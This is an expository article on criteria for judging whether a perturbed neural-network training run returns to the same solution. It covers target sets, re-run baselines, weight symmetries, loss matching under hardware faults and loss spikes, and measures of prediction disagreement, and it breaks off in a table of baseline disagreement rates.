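# Criteria for whether a perturbed training run returned to the same solution

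## What it means for a training run to return

Researchers who study how neural networks train often want to know whether a disturbance partway through changes where training ends. They usually test this by stopping a run at step t, copying the network, and making a small random change to one copy. They then train both copies to the end on the same data in the same order and compare the resulting networks. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to compare them.

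A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. Each step runs the network on a small group of examples (a batch), computes a score for how wrong the answers are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. A random number generator determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and it starts from a chosen number called the seed. Training again with the same seed reproduces the same run, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware.

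A paired-run experiment compares a perturbed run, the copy with changed weights, with a reference run, the untouched copy. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) gives both copies the same batches after step t, so that no new randomness can separate them and any final gap must result from the one change. The older design it adapts gives the copies different batches from step t onwards. This is closer to ordinary training, but it introduces new differences at every step, making it hard to tell how much of the final gap comes from amplification during training and how much from the differences in data. For this reason, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same-batches design on language models, analyses changes of batch order separately.

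Liu and colleagues perturb the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Their optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of squared gradients, and uses them to set the size and direction of the next step. Two copies with identical weights but different averages will take different steps. The full state of a run is therefore a triple (θ, m, v), where θ is the weights and m and v are the averages, and a perturbation can change any of the three.

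### Flint's definition

Outside machine learning proper, Alex Flint (2020) gives a fairly careful definition of a process that gets back on track. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a small set of target configurations, and that still tends to do so when disturbed on the way.

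Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. While the program is running, someone uses a debugger to overwrite x. The next steps correct for the change, and the program still ends with the same answer, which very few programs would do if someone changed a variable partway through.

Not every floating-point number is a safe value for x in this example, although Flint counts them all as safe. The function (x² − 2)² has two lowest points, √2 and −√2. Overwriting x with 100 makes the estimate diverge at the step size in Flint's code, so 100 is outside the basin. Overwriting x with −1 makes the program settle at −√2. Whether that counts as returning depends on the target. It does if the target is any x that makes (x² − 2)² nearly zero, but not if the target is the number the undisturbed program would have printed.

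The definition can't settle this, because it gives no answer until someone chooses a target set. The same holds for Flint's other cases. A young tree that loses some branches will still grow to full size, with its branches in different places. Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system because the target set includes every fully grown shape, but the tree would fail if the target were its original branches. Flint does not count a table of moving billiard balls, since nudging one ball changes where they all stop, but the table would qualify if the target were "all balls at rest".

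Readers of the essay found two further gaps. One reviewer pointed out that optimization comes in degrees, while a system either arrives in a set or doesn't, and preferred a utility function that grades all states. Others asked how small the target set has to be, and whether a set that leaves out a single configuration would still count.

Later work has not closed these gaps. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, replaces the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better, so that a system optimizes when it moves up the ordering. This removes the sharp boundary of the target set, but an ordering alone doesn't determine which of two trajectories climbs more strongly. That comparison also requires something like a probability measure or a utility function. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, which came out of a 2024 research camp, also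 finds the ordering alone too limited. *Defining optimization*, another Dovetail page, states that no formal definition is generally accepted.

### A target set for training runs

For neural networks the matter is easier in one respect, since researchers can measure how far apart two trained networks are. Write θ_ref for the final weights of the reference run. The target set is then

S = {θ : d(θ, θ_ref) ≤ ε}

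where d is some measure of difference between two networks and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a return. The basin of attraction at step t is the set of states from which training, continued from t to the final step T, ends inside S. Training is robustly convergent if that basin is wide. A verdict therefore needs a measure d, a tolerance ε, a family of perturbations and a training horizon T, and a claim that a run "recovered" says little until all four are on the table.

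Flint asks in how many dimensions a system tolerates disturbance, and how large a disturbance it tolerates in each. The √2 program tolerates changes to x but not, in general, to its other variables. A network has millions of weights, so experimenters can't test every direction and have to sample. Kwok and colleagues use two kinds of perturbation. Gaussian perturbations cover a broad range of directions by adding random noise to the weights, scaled in each layer to the size of its weights at the start of training. Batch perturbations add the gradient from one extra batch, a direction that training might well have taken on its own. A network could tolerate the noise and still be sensitive to the extra batch.

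The time horizon matters because training stops at a finite step, often while the weights are still changing. Flint suggests a time limit as a possible refinement of the definition because every physical system eventually runs down. Kwok and colleagues train until both networks reach similar performance. Liu and colleagues compare their branches after 200 steps and follow selected pairs for 1,000 or 2,000. A gap at step 200 may later widen or close, so a result at one horizon does not establish the result at another.

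The basin also depends on t. In training, the learning rate and the batch change from step to step, and the rule of motion changes with them. The basins at step 100 and step 10,000 are therefore different sets, and an experimenter has to test them separately. The reviewer who wanted degrees also called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant, because a system pushed from one point of its basin to another is still in the basin. This is right when the rule of motion stays the same.

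The simplest answer to the all-or-nothing objection is to report d itself as well as whether it fell below ε. Kwok and colleagues do this and look at how d grows with the size of the perturbation. The worry about how small d must be is harder to dismiss, because more networks count as returns as ε increases, from only those at no measurable distance from the reference when ε is zero to all of them when ε is large enough.

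### Absolute and relative targets

An absolute target is the same for every run, such as the set of all weights whose loss is below a fixed value L. A relative target is built around θ_ref, so it depends on the reference run. In the √2 program, the absolute target contains both roots, while the relative target contains only the root that the undisturbed program was converging to.

Relative targets can look like cheating, because one can always declare that whatever a system did was its target. *Defining optimization* calls these trivial targets. The reference run hits its own target trivially, since the target is a ball around that run's end point. All the evidence therefore has to come from the perturbed runs, which could miss the ball.

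*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks did well by an absolute target, but none returned by a relative one. The experiment started from a trained network, the anchor, and steered its weights step by step to other solutions of the same task that differed from the anchor in a chosen property, such as how the network represents its inputs internally. Ordinary training then resumed from each end point for 8,000 steps. The loss fell, but the weights moved only a little, the chosen property stayed where the steering had left it, and none of the networks came closer to the anchor. This shows that loss can fall without the network returning to where it was, but the experiment covers only one task and deliberate displacements, so it doesn't show that a random nudge of similar size would have the same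 effect.

### The re-run baseline

A natural yardstick for ε is the re-run baseline, the difference between two unperturbed runs that differ only in seed or data order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, reports that it initially compared training recipes without this baseline, on the assumption that the same recipe would score the same twice. When the project later varied the seed, the spread between runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

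The baseline is used differently for each kind of target. With an absolute target, it is a noise floor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model of 300 million parameters five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation in final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Two undisturbed runs would then typically differ by around 0.01, so a perturbed run that finishes 0.01 above its reference shows no sign of harm. With a relative target, the distance from the reference must be clearly below the baseline to count as a return to the same solution. If a perturbed run ends as far from its reference as a run from a fresh seed would, nothing particular to the reference has survived under that measure, however good the network is.

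The three standard deviations also differ from what we would expect if the two sources of chance simply added up, in which case changing both should give about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to establish this, but it fits an older observation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight in a network's first layer by the last bit of its 32-bit representation, the smallest possible change, before training and kept everything else the same. Across many runs, on both image classification and language modelling, performance varied roughly as much as it did under any other source of randomness.

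That doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, leaving only rounding differences between processors, and concluded that the intended random draws, not numerical noise, drive the spread in the generator's quality score. It also found that changing only the data order left most runs nearly identical but made a few much worse, a pattern that a standard deviation hides. So a baseline from one set-up is a poor guide to another, and it is better to keep the whole distribution than a single number.

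Baselines take a lot of compute because each point requires a full training run. For large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs less compute, the fluctuation of a benchmark score over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This may be enough for an absolute target, but a relative target still requires a second run, because one run can't show how far two runs drift apart.

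### One function, many weight settings

The ordinary distance between the two lists of weights is the most obvious choice of d but a seriously flawed one, because it can be large even when both lists compute exactly the same function.

A network with one hidden layer can be written as f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each hidden neuron separately. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P replaces W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Since σ treats every neuron alike, σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), and PᵀP cancels. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) uses this example to show that the output is the same for every input. This permutation symmetry holds for any σ that acts neuron by neuron. A layer of d₁ neurons has d₁! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

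Networks with the ReLU activation, σ(z) = max(0, z), also have a continuous symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2 computes the same function as one with weights 6 and 1. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled by a different α, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, while activations such as sigmoid and tanh do not allow this rescaling. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes more ways to change a network without changing its function, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or inserting a neuron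 with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.

A large distance between weights therefore does not prove that two runs reached different solutions. Researchers can reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring, but checking all d₁! orderings is infeasible, and the available algorithms find only an approximate match. Computing the same function does not prove that two runs reached the same solution either. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also rescales its gradients, so two networks that agree on every input may diverge under the same further training.

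What remains is to choose d to suit the question. Researchers use six kinds of evidence, and the same pair of runs can count as a return under one and not under another:

- The loss of the two networks, on training data or on new data, is the cheapest thing to compare.
- The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two networks give different answers.
- Similarity of internal representations, often scored with centered kernel alignment (CKA), concerns how the layers of each network arrange the same inputs.
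- Linear connectivity depends on the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights.
- Evidence about mechanism comes from changing the inputs or internal parts of each network, to find out which features and computations produce its answers.
- Further training on the same new data can bring out differences that the finished networks do not show.

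## Matching loss

The simplest way to judge whether a perturbed run returned is to compare its loss with the reference run's. In the notation of the previous section, d is the difference between the two losses, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Some experimenters compare the final training loss, which the training program records anyway. Others compare loss or accuracy on held-out data, which the network never trained on, because a network can reach a low training loss by memorizing. A more lenient version lets the perturbed run train longer and counts the extra steps it needs to catch up. A run that ends 0.02 above its reference fails at a tolerance of 0.01, but might match after a few hundred more steps.

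### The cost of a perturbation in steps

In *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018) derived an upper bound on this number of extra steps, which they call the iteration cost of a perturbation. They start from the idea that training tends to correct itself, since each step improves on the current weights, whatever they are.

Write one training step as x^(k+1) = f(x^(k)), where x^(k) is the list of weights after k steps. A perturbed run follows

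y^(k+1) = f(y^(k) + δ_k)

where δ_k is an arbitrary change to the weights, equal to zero at most steps. The analysis assumes linear convergence, which means that every step multiplies the distance to a solution x* by at most some c below 1. With c = 0.99, each step removes at least 1% of the remaining distance. The perturbed run has to shrink its distance at the same rate, at least on average.

Applying this assumption step after step gives

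‖y^(k+1) − x*‖ ≤ c^(k+1) · (‖x^(0) − x*‖ + Δ_T), with Δ_T = Σ c^(−ℓ) ‖δ_ℓ‖

where the sum runs over all perturbations up to step T, after which there are no more. (For random perturbations, the distances are averages.) So the perturbed run does no worse than an undisturbed run that started Δ_T further away. Working out how many steps each needs to come within a given distance of x*, and subtracting, yields the bound:

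iteration cost ≤ log(1 + Δ_T / ‖x^(0) − x*‖) / log(1/c)

With c = 0.99, a starting distance of 1, and a single perturbation of size 0.01 at step 500, c^(−500) is about 152, Δ_T is about 1.52, and the bound is log(2.52)/log(1/0.99), or about 92 steps. A direct calculation gives the same number. By step 500 the undisturbed run is 0.0066 from the solution, and the perturbation can push it out to 0.0166, which was its distance at about step 408, 92 steps earlier.

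The same perturbation delays the run by at most one step if it occurs at the start, but by up to about 542 steps if it occurs at step 1,000, because by then it is far larger than the remaining distance to x*. If perturbations never stop, the run may never reach x*. A perturbation of size 0.0001 at every step can keep it about 0.01 away, since the leftover error can be as large as c/(1 − c) times the perturbation.

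The bound describes the worst case. Qiao and colleagues found it fairly tight on a quadratic loss with four variables, although some random perturbations sped training up. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, random perturbations delayed training by much less than the bound, while perturbations directly away from the solution delayed it by nearly as much as the bound allows. Resetting a random share of the weights to their starting values, which is roughly what a partial hardware failure does, delayed training almost as much as perturbing them directly away from the solution.

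The assumption that every step leads towards the same x* holds for a loss shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss has many basins, and Qiao and colleagues note that a large enough perturbation can push a run into another one, where it converges to a different point and the bound no longer applies. In the √2 program, overwriting x with −1 therefore has an infinite iteration cost if the target is the original solution, but a modest one if the target is a low loss. Training on random batches also converges more slowly than the assumption requires. The effect of a perturbation should still fade, but the simple formula no longer gives the number of steps.

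### Faulty hardware as a perturbation

Some chips occasionally return a wrong number without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained fifteen servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for this fault. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical language models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference within a pair came from the fault. The fault is the perturbation in this experiment, and it can recur at any step.

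When the experimenters reset the faulty servers' weights to the healthy values after every step, the largest gradient error was only 5.1% of the gradient's size. Without the resets, the pre-training loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner, while the weights drifted steadily apart. One server matched its partner exactly until step 450 and then drifted quickly. Most servers drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors many orders of magnitude more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the separation and that the shape of the loss surface drives it. That seems right. They also conclude that the runs were heading for different minima, but the weight distances are weaker evidence for this, because two sets of weights can be far apart with no loss barrier between them.

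They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. As a re-run baseline, they repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy server with a different data-shuffling seed. The table gives test accuracy for three of the tasks and, in brackets, the disagreement rate with the original healthy run.

| Task | Healthy server | Healthy server, new shuffling seed | Faulty server (Node 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
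| CosmosQA | 90.79% | 89.50% (6.70%) | 90.53% (5.15%) |
| MathQA | 37.22% | 38.83% (56.75%) | 36.78% (42.24%) |
| OpenbookQA | 83.80% | 86.30% (18.70%) | 85.00% (16.80%) |

On most faulty servers, the fault changed no more answers than reshuffling the training data did. The exception was Node 6, which scored zero on CosmosQA. Its loss had jumped near the end of fine-tuning, too late to come down again. Nodes 4 and 7 had similar jumps in the middle of the run and finished with normal accuracy. That fits the idea of an iteration cost, meaning the extra steps a run needs to recover from a perturbation.

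Real faults occur unpredictably, so later studies injected faults deliberately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits inside the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. One set of runs lasted 1,000 steps, with a fault starting at step 500. A fault lasting one step left the average final loss at 4.30, the same as without faults, while a fault lasting nine steps raised it to 4.35. The spread between seeds was 0.006, so the longer fault had a real effect, although the roughly 500 remaining steps may have been too few to remove it.

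In a harsher test over 10,000 steps, faults occurred about once every 100 steps, and the smallest model finished with a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50. The fault-free runs had reached 3.61 some 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. This measures iteration cost for a neural network, using loss instead of distance to x*. As on the faulty servers, the weights moved away from the fault-free weights even in runs whose loss did not change.

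In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects, which keep corrupting calculations until training ends. Across 7,664 runs of two small GPT-2 models, they counted a run as unchanged if its final perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. They chose 1% because repeated fault-free runs varied by that much. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 1% change in perplexity is a change of about 0.01 in loss. Depending on model size and number format, 57–76% of runs were unchanged.

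Some of the unchanged runs spiked visibly and then returned to the fault-free loss curve. In others, the loss curve looked normal throughout while the weights gradually drifted. Among the runs that did change, some crashed and a few finished with a much worse model. In one 16-bit format, with the defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58 but the worst 5% of runs were above 192, so a typical result is a poor guide to the risk for any single run.

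Defects that began earlier did more damage. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the network being more sensitive early in training, but earlier defects also corrupt more steps, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Because the faults never stop, an unchanged run in this study shows tolerance of continuing disturbance rather than recovery after a disturbance ends.

Whether a fault's effect on loss fades or lasts depends partly on which part of the model it corrupts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted one component of a language model at a time, at 1% of steps. They measured the largest rise in loss during each run and the rise that remained at the final step, and divided each by the largest corresponding difference between repeated clean runs. Faults in the values that attention passes along, or in the layers that process each token separately, caused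 large rises that mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, caused small rises but left the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues explain that later operations shrink the immediate error, while the misdirected attention still distorts the weight updates. The size of a loss spike is therefore a poor guide to how much damage remains, although the runs covered only about 800 to 950 steps after the starting checkpoint, and the remaining differences might fade in a longer run.

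### When a loss spike counts as over

Sudden jumps in loss also occur in large training runs without any known hardware fault. Researchers who study these jumps define recovery in quite different ways.

*K2-V2* (2025) scores each step by how far its loss lies above the recent median:

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 · MAD_t)

Here y_t is the loss at step t, m_t is the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run, and MAD_t is the typical distance of the loss from that median. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, defines a spike as beginning when z_t exceeds 5 and ending once z_t stays below 2 for three steps in a row. This rule compares the loss only with its own recent values. If a spike left the loss permanently higher, the median would climb to the new level within about half a window, and the rule would record a recovery even though the loss was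 still higher than in a reference run.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, use a much looser rule because they are studying outright failure. They call a run diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its lowest earlier value for at least 600 consecutive steps, and stable otherwise. That threshold is dozens of times larger than the usual spread between seeds, so a run they call stable could still be far worse than its reference. When they trained four copies of a model on data containing 15% random tokens, changing only the seed, two diverged. They therefore train 20 seeds per setting and report the share that diverge. Likewise, if an experimenter perturbs a single run and it recovers, a run with another seed might not.

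Another difficulty is that engineers often intervene. *COPUS* (2026) describes how Google's PaLM team handled roughly 20 loss spikes by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each one and skipping the data that had triggered it. More recently, engineers have left narrow spikes alone, because the loss recovers within a few steps, and restarted only for wide ones. In one wide spike from the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and was still elevated more than 400 steps later. The engineers then discarded that stretch and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, so the spike does not appear in the final loss curve.

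Such deletions are common enough to distort the record. In the first phase of training that model, 184 of 267 spikes occurred on stretches that engineers later discarded. The spikes that looked worst are the most likely to be missing from the final curve, so an estimate based on that curve would overstate how often large models recover on their own. In the deleted stretches, training didn't return to a good state by itself; engineers restored it.

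### Where matching loss is enough

Matching loss has several advantages as a criterion. Loss takes little compute to measure, and it is the quantity that training minimizes. Engineers who need to finish a run despite broken hardware also often don't care which of many good networks they get.

Qiao and colleagues relied on this in a system called SCAR. When some machines fail, the usual procedure restores every weight from the last saved copy, which discards progress on the surviving machines. SCAR restores only the lost weights, so the model contains weights from different steps. It also saves the fastest-changing weights more often. In tests on several kinds of model, including a small neural network, SCAR needed 78–95% fewer repeated steps than the usual procedure after half of the weights were lost.

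Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, went further by keeping no saved copies of most of the network. If a machine holding a block of layers disappears, their method replaces the block with a weighted average of its neighbours. This doesn't recover the lost weights, and it isn't meant to. Training then needs more steps, but each step avoids the overhead of keeping backups. When each block had a 5–10% chance of failing in any hour, the method reached its target up to 12% sooner than a system in which machines duplicate each other's work. For this purpose, it would be wrong to reject the repaired network because its weights had changed.

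### What an average hides

Loss is an average over many examples, so increases on some can cancel decreases on others. If one network has losses of 0.2 and 1.8 on two examples and another has 1.8 and 0.2, both average 1.0, even though each does badly on the example where the other does well.

In Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning results on MathQA, changing the shuffling seed moved accuracy only from 37.22% to 38.83% but changed 56.75% of the answers. Many of those changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Language models' predictions can also change while their loss hardly moves, and two networks with equal loss may respond differently to later training.

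A model can get worse at particular tasks while its average loss stays the same. Partway through a late stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. The loss showed no spike, so monitoring it alone would have missed both the drop and the recovery.

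Tyagi and colleagues likewise found that some models with nearly normal perplexity did worse on two language-understanding tests. This is harder to interpret because benchmark scores can vary a lot between ordinary runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy on many benchmarks among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different seeds, while perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. A lower score after a fault is evidence of damage only if it falls outside that variation.

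### Why a fresh run passes

If an experimenter discards the network at step t and trains a new one from different random weights, the final loss will be almost the same, even though nothing of the reference run survives. Altenbernd and colleagues trained twelve 60-million-parameter models from different starting weights without faults, and all finished with a loss near 3.50, with a spread of 0.002. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a spread of 0.0027 for five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model. The spread can be larger when training is unstable. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), it was very small except at the highest constant learning rate, where some runs spiked and did not fully recover.

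If the tolerance comes from the spread between seeds, as the re-run baseline recommends, a fresh run is almost guaranteed to pass. A tighter tolerance only partly solves this. The clean runs of Xia and colleagues, which all continued from the same checkpoint, had final losses within 0.0005 of each other. If final losses follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.002, about one fresh run in eight would still land that close to the reference by chance.

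Comparing whole loss curves distinguishes runs better than comparing final losses. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs with the same starting weights and data order, and their loss curves differed by about 0.002 on average. Changing the seed for either the weights or the data order made the average gap at least four times larger. A close match along the whole curve is therefore some evidence that two runs shared both. It is weaker evidence about the final network, since runs with visibly different loss curves can still finish with the same loss.

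Fresh runs with equal loss differ in what they have learned. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined language models that differed only in seed by averaging their logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. With this kind of average, the combined loss can't exceed the mean loss of the separate models, and it equals that mean only if the models make the same predictions. A single model of 300 million parameters has a loss of about 3.60 on the fitted scaling curve, while three such models together scored below 3.43. That improvement of about 0.17 is roughly twenty times the spread of 0.008 between seeds for models of that size in the same study.

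## Agreement of predictions

Comparing two networks' answers input by input is a stricter test than comparing their losses, because a perturbed run counts as having returned only if it gives the same answers as its reference, including the same wrong answers. Researchers mostly use three measures of this agreement.

The disagreement rate is the share of predictions that differ between the two models. A classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability, and a language model's is usually its top-1 prediction, the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at a given position in a text. Both models are given the same preceding text, so a difference at one position doesn't affect later ones.

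KL divergence compares the full probabilities p and q that two networks give to every possible token v:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

The KL divergence between two networks' predicted distributions is zero only when the distributions are identical, and experimenters average it over many positions. KL divergence and disagreement can rank pairs of networks differently. If one network gives two tokens 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the networks disagree on the top token, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the second network gives them 99% and 1%, the networks agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is about 1.57.

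Exact match counts the prompts for which both language models generate identical text when they always output their most probable token (greedy generation). This is the strictest measure, because one changed token alters the context for every token after it.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two networks that are usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make their errors independently. Both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on which items are right 82% of the time. If the observed figure is 94%, the chance-corrected score is

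(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

Cohen's kappa can measure how much two networks agree on which items they get right, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate would agree on 98.02% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 98.5% gives a score of only 0.24. With more than two classes, both networks can get an item wrong with different answers, and the score still counts this as agreement.

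Accuracy also limits how much two networks can disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) points out that two networks with error rate ε can disagree on between none and a fraction 2ε of inputs. A disagreement rate of 15% is therefore close to the 20% maximum for networks with 10% error, but far below the 80% maximum for networks with 40% error.

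### Different answers at nearly the same loss

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to language models. They trained a model with 76.8 million parameters on web text for 5,000 steps, then did paired-run experiments from ten checkpoints. The perturbation was a random vector whose length was a chosen fraction of the weight vector's length, 10⁻⁵ in the main experiments.

In one experiment, 35.7% of top-1 predictions differed 200 steps after the weights were perturbed at step 2,000, as did 16.2% of the answers on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Only one of 128 generated texts, each 64 tokens long, was still identical. The validation loss was nearly unchanged.

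On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Each question has two options, so 14 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The chance-corrected score is (0.86 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507), or about 0.72. An accuracy of 56% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of these answers were probably close to guesses in both networks.

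The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none of the 200 answers. The contrast between the two checkpoints was still there after 1,000 further steps:

| After 1,000 more steps | Perturbed at step 2,000 | Perturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 disagreement | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| KL divergence (symmetric) | about 0.20 | 0.0004–0.0006 |
| Benchmark answers unchanged | 87% | 99% |
| Generated texts identical | 0% | 75% |

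Held-out loss differed by at most 0.06 within these pairs. That is small compared with the fall from 5.48 to 3.92 over the whole run, but several times the usual spread between seeds, which was below 0.01 in the previous section's experiments. A pair with a difference near 0.06 would therefore also fail a strict loss test.

Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to a difference in sensitivity between checkpoints, which they estimate with a score computed from the weights and the optimizer's memory. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is a simpler explanation for much of it. It falls during most of the run and is nearly four times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final separation between the two copies' updates correlated at 0.98 with the learning rate and only 0.64 with the sensitivity score. When Liu and colleagues predicted the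 separation in runs with new seeds, adding the score to simple statistics such as the learning rate gave no consistent improvement. So the copies perturbed at step 4,000 may have stayed together largely because their updates were small.

They also showed that damping the optimizer during the sensitive periods cut top-1 disagreement from 35.7% to 0.83% but raised the final validation loss by 0.11. Choosing the periods by gradient size worked about as well, with 0.76% disagreement.

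In a larger experiment they continued training OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged the results over 28 perturbations:

| OLMo-1B | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | 0.00056 | 0.00023 |
| KL divergence (symmetric) | 0.00088 | 0.00083 |
| Top-1 disagreement | 2.27% | 2.30% |
| Generated texts identical | 65.7% | 63.6% |
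| HellaSwag answers changed | 1.48% | 1.25% |

The loss gap between the perturbed runs and their references shrank by more than half, but top-1 disagreement stayed near 2.3%. A shrinking loss gap is therefore not enough to conclude that a run's predictions are returning to those of its reference.

Still, 2.3% may be a small difference for this model. In a pilot with another optimizer, Liu and colleagues perturbed OLMo-1B at step 1,000, and at most 1.9% of top-1 predictions differed after 200 steps. Training an unperturbed copy on different data for the same 200 steps changed 8.7% of predictions. The perturbed run stayed much closer to its reference than the run on different data did, which would count in its favour under a relative target.

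### Near-tied predictions

Many predictions can change while the loss stays almost constant, because a language model often gives its top two tokens nearly equal probabilities. Suppose these are 0.31 and 0.30. A tiny change can swap them, which changes the prediction. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, so it moves by only about 0.03, up or down depending on which token is correct. Over many positions these changes largely cancel.

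Liu and colleagues note that the top token can't change as long as every logit moves by less than half the margin between the top two logits.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measured how KL divergence relates to the share of changed predictions, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. When a perturbation changes the logits only slightly, the share of changed predictions grows in proportion to the size of that change, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size. The share of changed predictions therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence.

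Almeida Felicio altered finished models without training them further, but Liu and colleagues' results fit the same square-root rule. KL divergence was about 400 times lower for the copies perturbed at step 4,000 than for those perturbed at step 2,000, so the share of changed predictions should be about 20 times lower, falling from 27% to about 1.35%. The observed range was 1–1.5%. Even when KL divergence looks negligible, one prediction in a hundred can have changed.

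The conversion factor varied about fourfold between models and kinds of text, so KL values from different test sets are hard to compare. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, tracked disagreement much more directly. The median ratio of changed predictions to total variation was 1.05.

Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can also give the top two logits the same value, producing a tie. Almeida Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of positions. OLMo-1B also ran in a 16-bit format, so rounding in the outputs may cause part of its steady 2.3% disagreement.

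The share of texts that stay identical can't be calculated from the per-token disagreement rate alone. If each of 64 tokens had an independent 2.3% chance of changing, about 23% of texts would stay identical, but about 65% did for OLMo-1B. The changes probably cluster in texts with many tokens for which the model's top choices were nearly tied.

Near-ties do not account for every changed answer, since a network can evidently be fairly confident of an answer that a retrained copy would change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examined which predictions change when a model is retrained on a resampled version of its data. On every chemistry dataset in the study, disagreement with one extra training run identified the changing predictions better than a single model's uncertainty did.

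### How much ordinary runs disagree

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen measured how often re-runs disagree in their predictions, which provides a baseline. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an average accuracy of about 90%. Two copies disagreed on 10.7% of test images when every source of randomness varied, and on 10.6% when the copies differed only in the last bit of one starting weight.

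Most other networks behaved similarly:

| Task and network | All randomness varied | One bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Penn Treebank, language model | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| MNIST, small network | 0.56% | 0.30% |

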